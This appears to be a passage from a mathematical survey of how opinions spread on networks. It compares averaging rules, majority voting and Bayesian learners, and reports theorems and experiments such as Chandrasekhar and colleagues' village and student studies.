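The proof requires very small thresholds. With coin-toss signals on the line, δ = 0.1 and ε = one millionth, the averaging stage lasts about 33,000 rounds, and an opinion is then about as accurate as the average of 324 signals. Its typical error is 0.028, so almost a quarter of agents still miss the truth by more than δ/3, and the proof would need an even smaller ε. The simulation with rounding to hundredths suggests that much coarser rules can also limit a stubborn agent's influence.

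Amir and colleagues leave open whether the results hold if agents round to different precisions or update at random times. Their theorem also doesn't cover trees, or finite networks in which everyone is only a few links from everyone else.

### Voting with the majority

If m is 1 and opinions start at 0 or 1, rounding the neighbours' average means adopting the majority view. This rule is called *majority dynamics*, and the energy argument was originally developed for it. If each agent counts an odd number of votes, ties cannot occur, and every agent on a finite two-way network with L links settles into a repeating two-step pattern by round L. Mossel and Tamuz prove this by showing that the energy, suitably scaled, is a whole number, so it can fall only finitely many times.

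Let d be the largest number of votes that any agent in an infinite network counts. Gadi Moran, and later Yuval Ginosar and Ron Holzman, proved that every agent ends in a cycle of at most two steps if the number of agents at distance R grows by a factor below (d + 1)/(d − 1) per link. This condition allows some exponential growth. *Majority Dynamics and the Retention of Information* adds a limit on how often an agent's vote can differ from its vote two rounds earlier. On the line, where agents count their own vote and d is 3, this can happen at most 18 times.

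The true number there is at most one. Two neighbouring agents with the same vote keep it forever, because together they outvote any third agent. Between such pairs, votes may alternate from one agent to the next. Agents in an alternating stretch switch every round, but the stretch loses one agent at each end per round, so each agent eventually takes the vote of the nearer fixed pair.

Majority voting improves accuracy much less than averaging does. If each agent on the line starts with the right answer with probability 0.6, independently of the others, only about 66% end up right, and the rest stay wrong forever. Yet an outsider who sees all the final votes can still work out the right answer. *Majority Dynamics and the Retention of Information* proves this for every slowly growing network in which agents occupy only finitely many kinds of position, such as a line or a grid.

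Eli Berger constructed arbitrarily large finite networks in which, under majority voting, 18 agents who start with the same vote eventually impose it on everyone. No finite group can do this in an infinite network where each agent has finitely many neighbors.

The tree in which everyone has three neighbours lies exactly on the boundary of the growth condition, because the number of agents at distance R doubles each time R increases by one, and (d + 1)/(d − 1) is also 2. Majority voting can fail to settle there. Choose one agent as the centre, and let all agents at the same distance from it start with the same vote. Every agent has at least two neighbours further out, and these always agree, so they decide its next vote. The centre's vote in round t is therefore the starting vote at distance t. The starting votes can be chosen so that the centre's votes follow any sequence of zeros and ones,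 however irregular.

Random starting votes avoid this problem on the tree. *Convergence, unanimity and disagreement in majority dynamics on unimodular graphs* (2014), by Itai Benjamini and colleagues, proves that they almost surely lead each agent into a cycle of at most two steps on a large class of symmetric networks that includes regular trees. The paper also gives an infinite network where this result fails, and conjectures that it holds whenever degrees are bounded. Ties matter, however, because on trees where everyone has the same even number of neighbours (at least four), some agents almost surely change their votes infinitely often if they update at random times and break ties by coin toss.

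### Averaging directions on a circle

All the opinions so far have been numbers. Some quantities, such as compass directions, have no highest or lowest value, and averaging them can keep opinions changing even when the initial opinions are independent and random.

*Strictly weak consensus in the uniform compass model on Z* (Gantert, Heydenreich and Hirscher, 2019) studies agents on a line whose opinions are points on a circle. The agents meet in pairs at random times, and each agent's opinion moves a fixed fraction (at most half) of the way towards the other's along the shorter arc. If the two opinions are exactly opposite, they move along a randomly chosen arc.

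If all directions start within one half of the circle, they can be treated as numbers. If the starting directions are also independent and pairs meet halfway, every agent's direction converges to the mean, as Elboim and colleagues prove for pairwise averaging of numbers. Gantert and colleagues prove that if starting directions are instead independent and uniform over the whole circle, the expected difference between neighbours' directions tends to zero, but the agents don't approach a common direction, and any given agent's direction has probability zero of settling.

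Symmetry rules out a common limit. If all agents shared a limit, shifting them one place along the line would not change it. Because the starting directions and meeting times are independent along the line, any quantity unchanged by such a shift almost surely has one fixed value. But turning all starting directions by the same angle would turn the limit by that angle too, without changing how likely the outcome is. The limit would then be equally likely to point in every direction, so it could not have one fixed value.

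When opinions are numbers, the mean is a fixed reference point. The sum of two agents' distances from it never increases when they meet, and an agent's expected distance from it falls over time. When opinions are points on a circle and start out uniformly distributed, no point has these properties.

Over time, longer and longer stretches of the line point in almost the same direction, but the direction of each stretch keeps changing. Gantert and colleagues compare this with the voter model on a line that starts with zeros on the left and ones on the right. The two opinions always meet at a single boundary, which moves like a random walk. At a late time, any given group of neighbours almost certainly agrees, because the boundary is probably far away. But the boundary returns infinitely often, so each agent keeps switching.

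On the line with rings, neighbours' opinions also approach each other while every opinion keeps moving, but only from starting opinions that independent signals almost never produce. On the circle, independent uniform starting directions are enough to produce this behaviour. Gantert and colleagues conjecture that differences between neighbours also keep reappearing, less and less often, so that the differences shrink on average but don't almost surely tend to zero. They have only a partial answer for grids in two or more dimensions.

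## Bayesian learners on the same networks

Under the DeGroot rule, an agent gives its neighbours the same weights in every round, regardless of what they have learned or how often they repeat it. A *Bayesian agent* instead starts with a probability for each possible truth and updates these probabilities using everything it has heard and its knowledge of who listens to whom and how everyone updates. Its belief almost surely settles on every network, including the row of stars, where averagers' opinions never settle.

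Studies of Bayesian agents usually model the truth as a state S, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Given S, signals are independent draws from a distribution that depends on S. An agent's *belief* is the probability it assigns to S = 1.

### Why a Bayesian's belief settles

A Bayesian agent's expected belief in the next round equals its present belief. If an agent whose belief is 0.3 expected it to be 0.4 after hearing its neighbours again, it would already have reason to believe 0.4. This property makes the belief a *martingale*. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2013) point out in *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* that this martingale is bounded, because a belief stays between 0 and 1, and that bounded martingales almost surely converge.

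The reason is that large swings are improbable. Suppose a belief is at 0.3, and let q be the chance that it ever reaches 0.7. If we stop following the belief when it gets there, its average is still 0.3. Beliefs are never negative, so 0.7q is at most 0.3, and q is at most 3/7. The same argument applied to the probability of S = 0 shows that the chance of a return from 0.7 to 0.3 is also at most 3/7. The chance of ten such swings in a row is at most (3/7)^10, or about 1 in 4,800, and the chance of infinitely many is zero.

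For any two levels a < b, a belief at a has a probability of at most a/b of ever rising to b, so the probability that it makes this rise infinitely often is zero. A belief that never settled would have to rise infinitely often between some pair of rational numbers. There are only countably many such pairs, so the belief almost surely settles.

This proof does not depend on the network, so it holds even if links run one way, hubs are arbitrarily large, or the population is infinite. It fails for averagers because their opinions can move predictably, whereas a Bayesian who could foresee a drift would make the whole move at once. On the line with rings, for example, agent 0's opinion drifts in the same direction for thousands of rounds at a time.

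### Discounting what one has already heard

Bayesians would update differently from naive learners in the opening example of A, B and C. Suppose the three signals, 0 for A and B and 1 for C, are normally distributed and equally precise, and nobody had a useful estimate beforehand. After one round, B has heard both of the others and estimates the simple average, 1/3.

If B is Bayesian, it keeps that average, because A's and C's new opinions contain only signals that B has already counted. A and C know that B has heard everyone, so they adopt B's opinion in round two. All three end at 1/3, while averagers end at 2/7.

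The weight a Bayesian gives each opinion depends on who has heard whom. A hub's followers should give its first opinion no more weight than their own, but they should give nearly all the weight to its second opinion, which already contains all their signals.

This works in any finite, strongly connected group whose members announce their exact beliefs. Earlier research had shown that their beliefs become equal, and Mossel and colleagues prove that the common belief is the one they would hold if each had seen all the signals.

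The proof uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of S = 1 to that of S = 0, which add up across independent signals. Let Z_i be the log-odds from agent i's signal alone, Z the sum of the Z_i over all agents, and X the belief they agree on. Agent i knows both Z_i and X. If Z_i helped to predict the pooled belief once X was known, agent i would have used it and moved away from X. So, given X, each Z_i is uncorrelated with the pooled belief, and so is their sum Z. But the pooled belief is an increasing function of Z, so the two can be uncorrelated given X only if X determines Z. X is therefore the pooled belief.

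The signals must be independent given the state. Mossel and colleagues recall a well-known example in which each signal is a fair coin toss and S is 1 if the number of heads is odd. An agent's own coin gives no information about S, so every agent believes S is 1 with probability 1/2. The agents agree from the start and never learn anything, although all the coins together determine S.

### When agents see only each other's guesses

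People often see what others choose but not how sure those others are. In the main model of Mossel and colleagues, agents see their neighbours' earlier guesses and, in each round, announce only which state they think is more likely.

*Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2018) shows that such agents reach a form of agreement if their initial beliefs are *non-atomic*, meaning that no single value has positive probability. Either everyone's guess settles on the right state, everyone's settles on the wrong one, or everyone keeps switching between the two forever. In the last case, their beliefs settle at exactly 1/2, so tiny movements in belief keep changing their guesses.

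Signals that are simply right or wrong don't satisfy the condition, because they allow ties. Suppose agents in a long row receive signals that are right with probability 2/3, and follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced. Two neighbours with the same signal then never change their guess. For an agent in the middle of the row, the probability of having a wrong signal and at least one neighbour who shares it is 5/27, so at least about 19% of agents stay wrong forever. If agents announced beliefs instead of guesses, each could work out one more signal on each side in every round and would soon be nearly certain of the truth.

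### Why hubs help

Bayesian learning differs most sharply from averaging on networks with hubs. Mossel and colleagues prove that on every infinite connected two-way network with unbounded degrees, each Bayesian agent almost surely learns the state, even if agents see only their neighbors' guesses.

The proof has three steps. First, everyone's initial guess depends only on their own signal, so an agent with n neighbours hears n independent pieces of evidence in the first exchange, and its chance of being wrong after that is exponentially small in n. Second, an agent's accuracy never falls, because it remembers everything it has learned. Third, an agent can always copy a neighbour's last guess, so in the long run it is at least as accurate as each of its neighbours. This holds in both directions along every link, so all agents end up equally accurate. Since the network has agents with arbitrarily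 many neighbours, this common accuracy must be 1.

In the earlier example of a row of stars, v_1 has 100 followers, v_2 has 10,000 and v_3 has a million. Suppose each signal is right with probability 0.6. After hearing the first guesses, v_1 is wrong about 2% of the time, and v_2 is wrong with probability below 1 in 10^88. One round later, v_1 can match v_2's accuracy by copying it, and a round after that it can match v_3's.

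If the same agents average opinions, a single hub's signal repeatedly has a weight of about 0.45 in v_1's opinion. At those times, if S is 1, the opinion is about 0.78 when that hub's signal is right and about 0.33 when it is wrong. Rounded to 0 or 1, the opinion is right 60% of the time, no better than v_1's initial signal.

Bayesian and naive learners differ in the same way in large finite groups. Mossel and colleagues prove that if links run both ways and initial beliefs are non-atomic, the chance of everyone ending on the right guess tends to 1 as the group grows, whatever the network looks like. Their theorem has no counterpart to Golub and Jackson's condition that the largest influence weight must vanish.

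### Why Bayesians also learn without hubs

If degrees are bounded, no agent hears enough first guesses to be almost certain. Mossel and colleagues prove that Bayesians on infinite connected two-way networks still learn in this case, provided that agreement is guaranteed, but the proof is much longer.

Let p* be the infimum of long-run accuracy over all such networks. The first step shows that some network attains it. Any sequence of networks whose accuracies approach p* has a subsequence whose neighbourhoods match out to greater and greater distances. This subsequence has a limit network, where agents are no more accurate than p*.

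Consider two agents, u and w, who are very far apart on this worst network. All agents end in agreement, and u can eventually predict the consensus from the signals near u. Given the state, the consensus is therefore almost independent of the signals near w, so w can treat it as separate evidence and combine it with what w has learned from those signals.

Repeating this argument gives some agent three almost independent estimates, each right with probability close to p*. If p* were less than 1, the majority of the three would be more accurate than a single estimate. With p* at 0.8, the majority would be right with probability 0.896. The agent would then do better than p*, but everyone on the worst network ends with accuracy p*, so p* must equal 1.

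The proof doesn't establish how long learning takes, and Mossel and colleagues leave the rate as an open question, although the comparable theorem for averagers includes a rate.

Both results about guesses assume that agents report the state they currently think more likely. An agent who cares about later rounds might guess wrongly on purpose to see how its neighbours react. *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2012) studies such agents. It proves that they learn on "egalitarian" networks, where nobody watches more than a fixed number of others and everyone who is watched can hear back from the watcher through a short chain. It also gives two networks outside this class on which the agents fail to learn. The paper presents its results as benchmarks, not predictions, because the agents must know the entire network and make complicated inferences.

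### A Bayesian facing the rings

The Bayesian guarantee holds almost surely under the agents' own prior, and the averaging theorem for bounded degree holds almost surely when signals are independent. Neither covers deliberately arranged starting opinions. If the starting opinions on the line are arranged in rings of zeros and ones, a Bayesian's belief swings even more than an averager's opinion.

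Suppose the rings again end at powers of ten, and agents believe that each signal is independently correct with probability 0.6. They announce their exact beliefs in every round. By round t, agent 0 knows every signal within distance t. It can tell from its right-hand neighbour's last announcement how many more ones than zeros there were among the signals that neighbour knew. Agent 0 already knows all of those signals except the furthest, so it can deduce that one, and it does the same on its left.

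Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of S = 1 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each 0 divides them by 1.5. In round 10, agent 0 has heard 21 zeros, so the odds are about 5,000 to 1 in favour of S = 0. By round 100 it has also heard 180 ones, a surplus of 159 ones, and the probability of S = 0 has fallen to about 10^−28.

| Round | Zeros heard | Ones heard | Bayesian's probability of S = 1 | Averager's opinion |
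| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 21 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 100 | 21 | 180 | 1 − 10^−28 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 1,821 | 180 | 10^−289 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 1,821 | 18,180 | 1 − 10^−2,881 | 0.68 |

The averager in the last column uses the equal-thirds rule. Its opinion reflects the share of ones among the signals it weighs heavily, which never gets far above 0.8. A Bayesian's log-odds depend on the surplus, which grows about tenfold with each ring. The Bayesian also swings sooner because it gives distant signals full weight as soon as it hears them, while an averager's influence weights take about t² rounds to spread over a distance t. Agent 0's belief crosses 1/2 between rounds 20 and 21, and again between rounds 179 and 180.

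These swings don't contradict martingale convergence, because the pattern has probability zero under the agents' own model. If S is 1, an agent's odds for S = 0 are a martingale that starts at 1, so the chance that they ever reach K is at most 1/K. Whichever state is true, agent 0 must be nearly certain of the false one in round 100 or round 1,000. Under the agents' model, the chance that a Bayesian ever becomes that sure of a falsehood is at most about 10^−28.

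A different prior would change the outcome. Suppose agent 0 had initially assigned a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the signals follow exactly this ring pattern and have nothing to do with S. That probability rises to about 8% by round 10. By round 20 agent 0 is almost certain of the hypothesis, since independent signals would produce those 41 values in that order with probability only about 2 in 10^13. Agent 0 then stops treating the signals as evidence, and its belief settles at 1/2. This depends on the prior including the pattern that occurs, and nobody can list every possible pattern in advance.

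Averaging does not require a model of how the signals are distributed. Suppose the signals are zeros and ones and the true share of ones is 0.55, but the agents believe it must be either 0.4 or 0.6. Bayesian agents become certain that it is 0.6, because 0.6 fits the signals better than 0.4 does. Averagers on the line approach 0.55.

### A royal family that everyone watches

One-way links can prevent Bayesians from learning the truth even when their model is correct. Mossel and colleagues describe a network with a *royal family* of five, who all watch each other. The rest, the commoners, form a chain. Each commoner watches its neighbours in the chain and all five royals. One royal watches one commoner, which makes the network strongly connected.

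Suppose agents see only guesses, and signals are right with probability 0.6. All five royals receive the wrong signal with probability 0.4^5, or about 1%. Each commoner then sees five wrong guesses against at most three right signals, its own and those of its two neighbours, and adopts the royals' guess. From then on, the commoners' guesses give no information about their signals, because they would have guessed the same whatever signals they received. The royal who watches a commoner has seen at most one right signal against five wrong ones. The whole population therefore stays wrong forever with a probability of at least 1%, however many commoners there are.

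The hubs in the row of stars help because they hear as many people as hear them. The royals have an unlimited audience but hear at most five others, so the argument about well-informed hubs does not apply to them. The single link back to the commoners makes almost no difference, because information from the thousandth commoner could reach the royals only through a chain of hundreds of people who are all copying the royals. Mossel and colleagues show that learning succeeds if degrees are bounded and every link from one agent to another has a return path no longer than some fixed length.

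Announcing beliefs instead of guesses would also help. In a finite population, the single link back to the royals would then be enough for everyone to reach the pooled belief. The failure also disappears if signals can be arbitrarily strong. A few commoners would then have evidence that outweighs five royals, and in a large population they would not all go along with a wrong guess.

Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced the royal family in 1998, for agents who are not fully Bayesian. These agents learn from their own and their neighbours' results, but don't infer what a neighbour knows from the neighbour's choices. Bala and Goyal ruled out full Bayesian reasoning to keep the mathematics manageable, and found that such agents learn only in some cases. The later example shows that better reasoning alone would not have prevented the failures to learn.

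A related failure occurs when Bayesians act only once, in a fixed order, and each sees all earlier choices. If signals are right with probability 0.6 and the first two agents make the same choice, everyone after them copies it, which economists call an *information cascade*. If agents follow their own signal in a tie, an infinite queue settles on the wrong choice with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%. In the two-way networks above, all agents announce a first guess before hearing anyone else, so later copying cannot hide their private signals.

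### How hard the calculation is

A Bayesian agent that hears its neighbours' beliefs needs only a subtraction for each neighbour on the line, but on a general network it must work out which combinations of signals could have produced everything it has seen, given that its neighbours were doing the same.

*Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (2017) proves that computing a Bayesian agent's next action is NP-hard, whether agents reveal their beliefs or only a choice between two actions. So unless P equals NP, no method can do it efficiently on all networks. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018) strengthens this result to PSPACE-hardness. PSPACE includes all of NP and contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but possibly an enormous amount of time.

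The amount of computation grows quickly even in small groups. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) gives an algorithm for agents who each receive one of two signals and then exchange guesses. Seven people can have 2^7 = 128 combinations of signals, and the algorithm compares every pair of combinations, for a total of 16,384 comparisons per person per round. With 100 people, there would be about 10^60 comparisons.

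The calculation takes much longer under more realistic assumptions. If some of the seven might not be Bayesian, the calculation must also account for their possible types, and one that took a second takes four and a half hours. If everyone is Bayesian but may occasionally make a mistake, Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that calculating six rounds would take about 377 million years.

The Bayesian calculation is efficient when signals are normal and agents announce their estimates, and agents quickly reach the pooled belief. But Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2021), in *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents*, say the correct rule for general networks is so complex that they find it hard to believe anyone would use it.

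### Which rule people follow

Chandrasekhar and colleagues tested the two kinds of behaviour on 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka in 2011 and 350 students at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, in 2017. Participants played in groups of seven. The researchers showed them two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue ones, the other with the colours reversed, and chose one bag at random. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from that bag, so each signal was right with probability 5/7.

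In each round, participants guessed which bag it was. They then saw their neighbours' guesses on a sheet showing the whole network, and kept the sheets so that they did not have to remember earlier guesses. A game lasted six rounds on average. Each group played on three networks, which the researchers had designed so that the two rules would lead to different guesses. Each participant's pay depended on whether their guess in one randomly chosen round was right.

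Participants in this experiment could report only a colour, so the naive rule was majority dynamics, in which a participant's own last guess counted as a vote and also broke ties.

The sharpest differences involve *clans*, which are groups of at least two people who each have at least as many links inside the group as outside it. If everyone in a clan follows the majority and they all make the same guess, they never change it. The smallest example is two neighbours on a line who make the same guess. Other tests use pairs in which B sees everything that A sees and more. A Bayesian A should copy B's last guess, and a Bayesian B should learn nothing from A after A's first guess.

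| Behaviour, as a share of relevant cases | Villagers | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clan stayed on a wrong guess that Bayesians would have changed | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| A participant failed to copy a neighbour who saw everything they saw and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| A participant followed the naive rule after they could have known the majority of all signals | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| A participant reacted to a neighbour who could have learned nothing new | 93.1% | 61.4% |

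A group of Bayesians who all knew each other to be Bayesian would score zero in every row. The villagers come close to the naive rule, and the students fall between the two. Some of the student figures are based on few cases, with only 33 for the clans.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues also estimated the share of Bayesians directly, using a model in which each person is either naive or a Bayesian who knows that others may be naive. They estimated the share at 10% for the villagers (standard error 13 percentage points) and 50% for the students (standard error 18 points). The villagers' share is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the students' could plausibly be from about 15% to 85%. Under either rule, people departed from the predicted guess about 13% of the time.

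Because of those mistakes, by the fourth round 58% of sessions contained someone who had seen a sequence of guesses that is impossible under the Bayesian model. The researchers therefore used only the first three rounds to analyse individual decisions, and estimated shares of 10% and 40%.

The two groups differed in country, year and setting as well as schooling, so the comparison can't show that education caused the difference. Still, the difference means that a share estimated in one group may not necessarily apply everywhere.

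Even a minority of naive people can stop a large population from learning if everyone exchanges only guesses. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove this for large networks in which a fixed fraction of people belong to clans of limited size. Some clans consist entirely of naive people who all start with the wrong signal, and the Bayesians around them cannot change their minds. In simulations on the networks of 75 Indian villages, with everyone naive and signals right with probability 0.6, 20% to 25% of people stayed wrong on average. On networks of bounded degree, a large population would learn if people averaged exact numbers instead.

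Other experiments are closer to the DeGroot rule in this respect. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe one with groups of four in which participants could pass on any number, and their final estimates showed the double counting that averaging predicts. An earlier experiment with groups of three fitted Bayesian behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues conclude from the experimental literature that rules like DeGroot's describe most people better than Bayesian updating does.

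Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used larger networks in *Learning in Networks*. One linked people at random, another was divided into groups with most links inside them, and the third was a royal family network, with a few celebrities and many local links. Participants in the royal family network were more likely to agree on the wrong answer, and those in the divided network were more likely to keep disagreeing. Both results match what DeGroot updating predicts. But the wrong consensus is weaker evidence for DeGroot updating than it seems, because a royal family can mislead Bayesians too.

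None of these experiments can show whether opinions would settle in an infinite population. In a group of seven, nobody has more than six neighbours or is more than six links from anyone else. Even someone who saw all seven signals would pick the wrong bag about 11% of the time, so no rule could have led participants to certainty. On the line with rings, averagers' opinions don't make their first large swing until about round 3,100, and no experiment has tested whether people would still follow the same rule by then.
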